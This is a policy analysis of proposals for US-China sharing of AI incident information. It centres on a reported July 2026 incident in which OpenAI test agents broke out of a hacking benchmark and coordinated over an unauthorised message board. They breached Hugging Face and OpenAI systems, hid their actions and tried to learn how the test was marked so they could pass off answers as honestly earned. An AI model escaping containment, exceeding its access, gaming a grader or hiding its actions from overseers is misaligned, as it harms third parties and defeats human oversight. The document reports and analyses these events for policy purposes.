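# Sharing AI Incident Information Between the United States and China

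## What is being proposed, and how far have the two governments got?

The United States and China lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence, and each has reason to worry about an accident in the other country. An AI system that escapes a company's test environment can reach computers anywhere in the world. If that happened, the company's home government would have to decide whether to tell its main rival, how soon, and in how much detail.

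Until 2026 the two governments had no dedicated arrangement for sharing information about AI incidents. In September 2026 they agreed to create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents and a government dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They have published very little about how either would work. Some American analysts want disclosure to go well beyond a warning, with American specialists meeting Chinese officials to explain a real incident and take questions.

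### The briefing proposal

The most concrete proposal is in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published in September 2026, shortly before American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI. The paper recommends that the American side open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped containment and hacked the company, which hosts AI models and data. The Chinese side would then ask any questions it wanted.

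The briefing was meant as the opening move in a longer conversation. Once it was over, the Americans would ask outright whether China was open to "pacing the frontier", a phrase from an open letter by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. It means deliberately moderating the speed at which the most advanced AI develops. The Center for American Progress hoped for five results if the answer was encouraging:

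- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, a phrase that came from a Chinese state television post about Beijing's terms for talks
- a working group with a date to meet
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

So the briefing served as evidence for a request. A government could accept the briefing without agreeing to the request, and might want it even if it thought pacing was a bad idea. The think tank argued that the two sides could talk seriously without trusting each other, as long as each understood how bad a loss of control over advanced AI could be. The briefing was supposed to give them that understanding.

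In support, it quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner thought that a powerful way to influence China was "just to honestly show what we're observing and what we're doing about it". She called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" yet of how it might look when people lose control of an advanced system. Her remarks imply that an actual event persuades where a forecast does not, and that the United States should be candid with Beijing about its response as well as its failure.

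Toner had already drawn on the same event in an op-ed for *Fortune*, which CSET's *Helen Toner* (2026) summarises. She argued that American oversight concentrates on testing models before release and misses the risks from powerful systems that companies use internally. This matters for the proposal because incidents inside a company are the ones a foreign government is least likely to learn about unless somebody tells it.

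Toner has sounded less hopeful about government talks in general. Toner told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that governments agree on very little about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board): what it is, whether it could come soon, and whether it poses major risks. Negotiating solutions is very difficult when the parties do not agree on what the problem is. Toner also saw little sign that China's leaders expected such systems imminently, as many in Silicon Valley do. This could be a reason to doubt that talks will make progress, or the best reason for a briefing, which would aim to build a shared understanding of the problem. The answer depends on whether Chinese officials would take the evidence at face value.

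### What the terms mean

An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes serious harm, or nearly does. Near misses matter because a model's escape attempt that engineers stop halfway can reveal as much as a completed one, even though it may harm no outsiders. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, so its bad output can lead directly to a break-in.

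Loss of control is the hardest of the terms to define. Here it means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The Center for American Progress uses the term for both misalignment, where a model pursues goals its makers did not want, and the inability to control a model. It also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that the phrase has many definitions in China. An American official who reported a "loss of control" to Beijing therefore could not assume that the reader would understand it the same way.

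People also use "sharing incident information" to mean four different practices. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing gets onto the open internet and starts copying files from servers in several countries, including China.

A law might require the company to report this to an American agency within a set number of days. Under such mandatory company reporting, a firm informs its own government, which need not tell anyone abroad.

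On the Monday night, Washington might send Beijing a brief incident notification saying that an American system is loose, what kinds of servers it is attacking, and that the United States is trying to shut it down. A notification is valuable because it is fast, so it will usually go out before anyone understands the cause, and some of it may turn out to be wrong.

A technical briefing would follow, perhaps weeks later, once investigators had worked out what happened. Specialists would meet the other side to explain the findings and answer questions.

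Routine information sharing happens on a regular schedule, whether or not there has been an incident. Officials or scientists meet and compare, for instance, how they test models before release.

A duty officer with a script can send a notification, but a briefing needs somebody who has studied the logs and can explain why the safeguards failed. A briefing also reveals much more about the sender than a short warning does, because the other side can ask questions. In September the two governments agreed on notification and on a dialogue that might grow into routine sharing, but neither has publicly committed to briefings.

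### Geneva and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit near San Francisco the previous November. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting focused on military applications and the delegations were mismatched. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

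The two governments' summaries of the meeting had little in common. The White House said that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that its side had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, and that the United Nations should be the main venue for governing the technology. No second round followed before Biden left office in January 2025. This was probably partly because the delegations were mismatched, which left technical specialists with few counterparts with whom to continue the work, and partly because each side had come with a grievance that the other did not want to discuss. Biden and Xi did agree in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no system for reporting accidents.

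The Geneva talks suggest one problem with the briefing proposal, that a technical briefing may accomplish little if the audience is diplomats.

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the subject, though the White House gave little sign of this in presenting the trip. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May had a headline about historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. In the short report of the briefing by the state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo was answering a question and named neither a date nor the officials who would take part.

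Outside observers were cautious. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists in US-China technology relations, the editors wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels. Four months later, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) said more bluntly that the leaders had talked about guardrails and signed nothing.

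One lasting change, observed by analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai who drew on a Reuters report, was that AI moved from the diplomats and science officials who handled the first round to the two countries' trade negotiators. The analysts attributed the move to the trade teams' frequent meetings and comparatively stable channel. They also expected it to pull the AI talks towards trade-related matters such as export controls. Both points seem sound. The trade teams have kept meeting, which the Geneva delegations did not. But the people who now handle AI safety for the two governments spend most of their time on tariffs, and they have even less claim to technical expertise than the Americans who went to Geneva.

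### The September agreement

The July incidents had given the trade teams something specific to discuss when they met in New York in September, but it was not certain that they would discuss it. The Center for American Progress noted a report denying that AI would be discussed at all. On 8 September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, had ruled out a pause in AI development on the ground that China would not pause either. Press reports before the meeting pointed to a narrower American agenda of AI-directed cyberattacks, with a suggestion that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information about threats. Companies would then have shared information with each other, with governments playing a less direct role.

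On Sunday 20 September, Bessent proposed that the US and Chinese governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, and presented the arrangement as a communication channel, not a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment had not been open to negotiation. Beijing has sought to reopen those controls more consistently than any others.

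The Chinese side gave no public answer. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Xinhua's report, carried by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges during consultations on economic and trade issues. Stanciuc pointed out that Xinhua did not address the American proposal. In the remarks Stanciuc relates, Bessent, Greer and Li did not mention a briefing on Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the Americans gave one.

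Xi arrived in Washington that week. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, the reverse of what many Americans would expect. As the visit ended on Friday 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had reached no formal AI agreement. They added that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Late that night the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit, which included the dialogue and the incident channel. Beijing released its own text on Saturday.

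ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts together. Their wording is almost parallel, which suggests that officials negotiated it, and the differences are small enough to set out in a table.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
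| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The first row drew the headlines. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, but researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a machine far beyond human ability, and an official who took "SI incidents" in that sense could conclude that a mishap with an ordinary commercial agent falls outside the channel. Whoever writes the operating rules will need to rule out that reading. The dates matter less, although "in November" is a firmer commitment than "by November". Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments evidently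 regarded the dialogue as already under way.

The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists the AI items between cooperation against drug trafficking and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Separately from the eight outcomes, it reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An accident with a military AI system might therefore be reported through a different channel from an accident at a company, or through both channels.

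American officials quickly stated limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's comment on 28 September was warmer, and The Express Tribune (2026) reported it under the headline *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*.

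In September the two governments agreed to two things the think tank had asked for: a red phone, at least on paper, and a month for the next meeting. Neither government announced an agreed definition of a security threat or any understanding about pacing, and they issued separate texts instead of the joint statement the think tank had wanted.

### November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes from the prepared remarks. According to Bessent, the dialogue should help protect both countries from dangers they have in common and keep either side from misreading the other. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement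 in command. They had also agreed, Bessent said, to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

The part about testing was new. Officials had until then spoken in general terms of exchanging views on risks and benefits, whereas this described routine information sharing on a specific subject. The channel had been mentioned before, and more than six weeks after the summit Bessent was still speaking of an agreement to set it up. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) led readers to expect progress on both when the presidents met in Shenzhen the following week.

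Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had reached an agreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he described it as an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations.

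The two accounts do not match. Bessent announced an agreement about weapons and war. Xinhua reported a general remark by Xi about AI safety, and did not mention military use or say that Trump had agreed to anything on the subject. Both may be describing the same part of the conversation. But Xinhua did report one agreement from the meeting, to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so brevity alone probably does not explain why it did not report a military one. Over a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

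Neither account mentions the incident channel or any session of the dialogue that the Chinese text had promised for November, though the two sides may have held a session quietly at working level. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent used any such phrase in the reports above, and BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so the claim deserves little weight without a better source. The same article reports Trump as saying that the two leaders had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed what the word means.

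*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug amid new friction over chips. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. The minister in charge of building a warning line to Beijing thus also sees Beijing's AI industry as a threat. Rivals are the ones who need such a line, but they will also read each other's messages with suspicion.

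### What the governments have left undefined

The day after the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using it or what kind of notification each side would give. Both points were still unclear on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

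The threshold is the most important of these, and American officials have described it in three ways. The proposal of 20 September covered incidents that amount to national security events. Five days later the fact sheet referred only to "SI incidents", which it did not define, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious" ones. If a faulty agent wiped the patient records of a hospital chain, most people would call the incident serious, but few would call it a matter of national security. The Hugging Face break-in is a borderline case, since an American company's model attacked another company and no government was the target. Under the national security test, an official could decide in good faith that Beijing did not need to know about it. It is even less clear whether near misses would qualify.

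According to EconoTimes, Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models". That works well enough for systems running on a company's own computers, but badly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which Chinese companies release in large numbers. If a criminal group in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, Beijing might know nothing about it, and Washington would have the information to report. The public statements leave open whether a government should also send a warning when it is the victim.

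Neither government has named an office, a duty roster or a contact for the channel. The Treasury has led the negotiations for the United States and a vice premier has led them for China, but that does not settle who will staff the channel around the clock. A finance ministry does not normally monitor AI incidents. The choice of staff will also affect what the channel can carry, as Geneva showed, because a technically trained officer can ask useful follow-up questions, while a protocol officer will pass the message up and wait.

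Nobody has said whether an alert would name the company, describe the method of attack, or even state that the system was still running. A recipient would need some of this within hours to protect its own networks, but a sender has reasons to withhold much of it. Governments usually settle such questions by agreeing on a form for officials to fill in under pressure. Neither side has published such a form or said that it is drafting one.

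The proposed briefings would be a way to follow up on alerts sent through the channel. An official in Beijing who receives a three-line warning will want to know how the incident happened and whether it could happen again, and the natural response is to send people who can explain. None of the official texts provides for this. Under the September wording, a government could send an alert and refuse to answer any questions about it without breaking its commitment. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they already have unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to discuss.

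## What happened in the Hugging Face incident, and what has been published?

The Hugging Face incident, which the Center for American Progress wanted American officials to explain to Beijing, began as a routine test. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an AI agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

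Some of the tasks may be impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and the agents that misbehaved were mostly stuck on tasks like these. Without any human telling them to, agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and some tried to hide their actions.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its safeguards on. Those shares come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint investigation published by METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI.

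Hugging Face suffered the most harm. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into a public part of the site. The company said in its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

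The agents also got into four accounts on four other online services, though OpenAI (2026) saw no evidence of wider damage to those providers. They attacked OpenAI itself too, and had administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. Agents running on another unreleased model took part in the attack on OpenAI, so the usual count of two models applies only to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

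### How the companies worked it out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security signals. Its security team stopped the activity on its systems. METR and Redwood found that the attack also died down because many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July.

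On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, which at first seemed unconnected to the breach at Hugging Face. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them while cleaning up after the breach. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI stopped the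 tests, and by 25 July it had halted all work with the research model.

The AI incident channel would have been of little use here, even if it had existed in July. On the 16th, Washington could have told Beijing that an AI system of unknown origin had broken into an American company, but Hugging Face was already saying so publicly. Washington could not have named OpenAI before the 20th, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on the 21st. A government alert is more useful when the company responsible finds the problem first or does not plan to publish it.

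OpenAI had seen signs of trouble earlier, in a series of near misses. In late May, a team there saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system, and OpenAI later established that agents had done it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI promptly told the maker of the affected software about the flaw, but the public learned of the agents' involvement only because of the later attack.

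### What the numbers count

Reports have put the size of the swarm at 700 and at 1,200, and both figures are correct counts of different groups. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that week. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, wrote that OpenAI had launched around 1,200 agents, mistaking the number that used the message board for the number in the whole test. The investigators also read about 1,300 transcripts (records of what a single agent did and how it reasoned), a figure that could be confused with the number of agents. For a briefing that needs one number for the attack, 700 is the appropriate figure.

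Hugging Face's final count was about 17,600 actions. These took place over four and a half days according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, but two and a half according to The Decoder. The shorter period fits OpenAI's dates for the break-in itself, 11 to 13 July, and the longer one probably includes the agents' activity before it.

### How the account came out

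OpenAI's statement of 21 July was short and preliminary. Within days, AI executives were demanding more information, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but would not say when it would be published.

Hugging Face moved faster, publishing a detailed technical timeline on 27 July, according to noze. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) linked to the timeline on the 28th, so the date of the 29th given in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) must be too late. By the 28th, JFrog, which makes the software the agents had exploited inside OpenAI, had published fixes and credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

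OpenAI executives first spoke publicly about the incident on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. The main news, according to Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), was how long the agents had been communicating before the attack. On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published their 91-page study. Both also came out in Chinese, according to ChinaTalk. METR's Chinese-language site links to a full Chinese text of the study and carries a notice that AI did the translation and may have made mistakes. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September.

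Later accounts revised two parts of OpenAI's first statement, published on 21 July. That statement described the more capable of OpenAI's two models as "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. The first statement also said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out a way to produce the answers days earlier, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was marked, so that they could pass off those answers as honestly earned.

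OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes an attempt to steal solutions. The company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives both explanations. It adds that OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to get past, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The difference matters to anyone using the incident as evidence about loss of control. A model looking up answers is a familiar kind of cheating, but hundreds of agents working together to deceive an examiner is more worrying to report to another government. An American official who briefed Beijing in late July would have described a model looking up answers.

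### What the record contains and what it leaves out

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood study. According to the study's opening page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The only reason the investigators give for any redaction is intellectual property, and they do not mention national security.

| Subject | Published | Withheld or missing |
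|---|---|---|
| Models | The two models, their shares of the attack and the research model's approximate scale | Some context on how OpenAI trained and used the research model |
| Agents' reasoning | Up to 30 verbatim excerpts in the independent study, with others paraphrased, and a selection from OpenAI | The full transcripts |
| Scale | Numbers of agents and messages | Some quantitative detail about the transcripts |
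| Instructions | The kind of task and its main rule | The exact prompt |
| Victims | Hugging Face and the damage to it | The name of a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", where agents used a customer's account |
| Course of the attack | Day-by-day accounts, with code and system evidence from Hugging Face | Code from OpenAI's side |
| Response | Dated shutdown steps and planned safeguards | The results of OpenAI's continuing review of how it handles such incidents |

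Forlini noticed the missing prompt, and OpenAI did not answer her question about it. She also found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's. That is fair with regard to code, but OpenAI's report still describes the attack in enough detail to interest a specialist. That detail is now public, whether or not all of it was safe to publish.

Some of the gaps come from the terms of the investigation. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the agents' actions and reasoning between 26 June and 13 July. They did not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would be adequate. OpenAI discusses most of these topics in its own report. For example, it says that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before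 the agents breached Hugging Face. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company it hired, helped to validate the key findings.

The independent study also has weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model. Because the transcripts were so long, they left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that those agents had misled them. They also said that some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, though they stand by their conclusions. I would trust the broad findings, which rest on the transcripts and more than 70,000 recovered messages and files, but the detailed explanations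 of why agents behaved as they did are less certain.

### What GLM-5.2 did

Some early coverage credited GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with helping to defend Hugging Face. For instance, the picture caption on Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) refers to a Chinese model "offering a defensive solution".

Hugging Face's own notice describes a smaller role for GLM-5.2. The company attributes the original detection to its monitoring system and says its staff used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack. This required giving a model large volumes of real attack commands. Staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, which also avoided sending the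 stolen credentials outside the company. They used it to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out the sequence of the attack and which credentials the agents had touched. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* also distinguishes the detection from the investigation.

The best evidence that GLM-5.2 played a larger role in the defence is a remark to CNBC by Yacine Jernite, who heads machine learning at Hugging Face. Jernite said the company had used the model to analyse the attack and had been "able to contain it very quickly using this model". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went through both August reports and found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk quotes both and sides with Patel.

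The two accounts may describe different stages of the response. A list of compromised credentials helps a company shut out an intruder permanently, which people in security often call containment. But nothing published shows that GLM-5.2 blocked the agents while they were active. An American briefer should say that a Chinese model helped with the investigation, which is true and harmless to admit, but should not agree that it stopped the attack.

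### What a briefing could add

By the time the Center for American Progress made its proposal in September, Chinese officials could read both August reports in Chinese. *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, had drawn heavily on them in an article on 29 August. Officials would learn very little from a briefing that repeated this material. They would have learned a good deal from a briefing in late July, when OpenAI had published only its short statement and a few updates, though some of the information would have been wrong.

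The most useful thing left to offer is the chance to ask questions, especially about decisions made inside OpenAI. The published reports show that staff let a test continue on 27 June after tracing an alert to it, and that what one team saw in May was not apparent to the leaders handling the July outage. The reports give little explanation for either. Any government that supervises AI companies would want one, because the same thing could happen in its own laboratories. Providing it would not require revealing how to carry out an attack.

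A briefing could also cover the conflicting accounts of the agents' motive and whether other companies have had similar incidents. Some of this is already public. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed in April that a preview of its Claude Mythos model had left its test environment and reached the internet, and Painter's Senate testimony discusses patterns across the industry. The companies cannot give Beijing an official judgement of how common such events are and whether the new safeguards work.

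The largest gap in the published accounts is the American government's role. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised its own models, according to The Decoder, but OpenAI's report has no section on what any agency did next. A government briefer could say when officials learned of the attack, whether they had checked OpenAI's account against their own evidence, and what they would do if it happened again.

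## Which incident details can be shared without giving away an advantage?

OpenAI and Hugging Face published so much about the July incident that an American official briefing Chinese officials in September would have had few secrets left to protect. The next incident may happen at a company that publishes nothing. American officials would then have to decide, one by one, which of the company's findings to share with China. Whether the law allowed them to share any would be a separate question.

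A reasonable working definition of non-sensitive information is any detail that does not materially help a rival build a stronger model, repeat the attack or defeat the sender's defences. A detail should meet all three conditions before it goes to Beijing.

The stronger-model test is meant to prevent capability leakage, the transfer of knowledge that helps the recipient build more powerful AI. A rival laboratory can't learn how to train a model from the date of a break-in, but the recipe used to train the attacking model could save it months of work.

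To apply the repeat-attack test, officials have to consider everyone who might read the notice. A Chinese ministry that receives a warning may forward it to hundreds of companies, and a description of an unpatched security flaw could then reach criminals even if nobody in the ministry misused it.

The defences test covers how the sender notices an attack and how quickly it reacts. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts about a model to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Other laboratories would do well to copy the rule, but an intruder who reads it learns roughly how long he has. OpenAI was probably right to publish it, because it helps a careful laboratory much more than it helps an intruder. The definition includes the word "materially" to allow for cases like this.

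### Research on cooperation between rivals

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers the related question of which kinds of safety research countries such as the United States and China could do together. It describes four risks. Joint work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, or help one rival in particular to catch up. It might also expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. Finally, it might give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in shared software.

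Both capability risks fall under the stronger-model test, and the risk of exposing sensitive information is close to the defences test. The backdoor risk matters less here because a written notice gives the recipient no access to the sender's systems. The list has no close equivalent of the repeat-attack test, probably because research partners do not normally give each other a working method of attack.

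Bucknall and colleagues then rated four areas of work against these risks. Shared protocols, meaning agreed procedures and standards, had the lowest ratings, with "minimal" on all four risks. Methods for verifying claims about AI systems came next, with minimal ratings on both capability risks and ratings between minimal and moderate on the other two. Evaluations of what models can do carried a moderate risk of exposing sensitive information, and shared infrastructure carried a moderate risk of both that and harmful action. The paper concluded that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols, but that governments should not rule out the other two areas.

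The paper classes standards for AI incidents as protocols, and suggests that a common definition of an incident would be a good foundation. Its reasoning is that two governments writing a standard mostly write down what both already know. That is a good argument for agreeing on a reporting form, but filling in the form may be less safe. An honest report on the Hugging Face incident would describe a test of hacking ability, and the paper is much more cautious about such tests. Techniques for getting a model's best performance in a test can also improve the model in ordinary use, and tests of cyberattack skills can draw on knowledge that a government wants to protect.

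The paper's ratings are reasoned judgements, and it does not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. It also dates from April 2025, more than a year before hundreds of AI agents broke into a company on their own initiative. A negotiator can fairly cite the paper in favour of a common template, but it gives much weaker support for any particular disclosure.

### The fields of an incident report

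The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has already published a candidate for the template in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). OECD staff collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

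In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, named the OECD framework as one possible basis for a template that the United States and China could share. They wrote after the May summit, when no incident channel existed. They wanted a channel to carry factual, technical information about incidents and exclude intelligence, accusations of blame and wider disputes over AI governance.

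The framework would need some changes first. The OECD designed it so that anyone could report an incident, and its staff expected to build it into a public database, which is why supporting material is mandatory while the date and country are optional. A warning to a rival government should instead require the date and country, which are among the safest and most useful details, and make supporting material optional, because that is where somebody would attach the transcripts. Another optional field is for the steps needed to reproduce the incident, which are helpful when a chatbot gives bad medical advice but should not be sent after a cyberattack. The framework has a field for actions taken, but none specifically for whether the system is still running or whether a copy of it has got out, which a foreign government would probably want to know first.

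The OECD's definition of an incident is also too broad for a bilateral channel. It includes breaches of intellectual property rights, so the OECD's public incident monitor has an entry headed *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026). If the channel accepted complaints like that, it would soon fill up with trade grievances. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, and would handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere.

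The framework's severity scale is worth keeping unchanged. It runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the form would cover near misses. However, China does not belong to the OECD, and its officials may prefer a form without a foreign organization's name on it.

The table below applies the three tests to the main details of a cyber incident. The ratings are judgements, and other kinds of incident, such as an accident involving an AI system that designs biological viruses, would need stricter ratings.

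| Detail | Nearest OECD field | Helps build a stronger model? | Helps repeat the attack? | Reveals defences? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, place and type of event | Title, description, date, country | No | No | Slightly, if it shows how long detection took | Share at once |
| Harm | Severity, type and amount of harm | No | No | No | Share at once |
| Containment status | Actions taken | No | Slightly, while the system is running | Slightly | Share at once |
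| Affected third parties | Stakeholders, industry, critical infrastructure | No | Yes, if they are still vulnerable | Slightly | Share country and sector, and names when it is safe |
| Technical traces | Supporting material | No | Slightly | Yes, to some extent | Share what others need to check their own systems |
| General cause | The AI system's connection to the incident | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | Share in outline |
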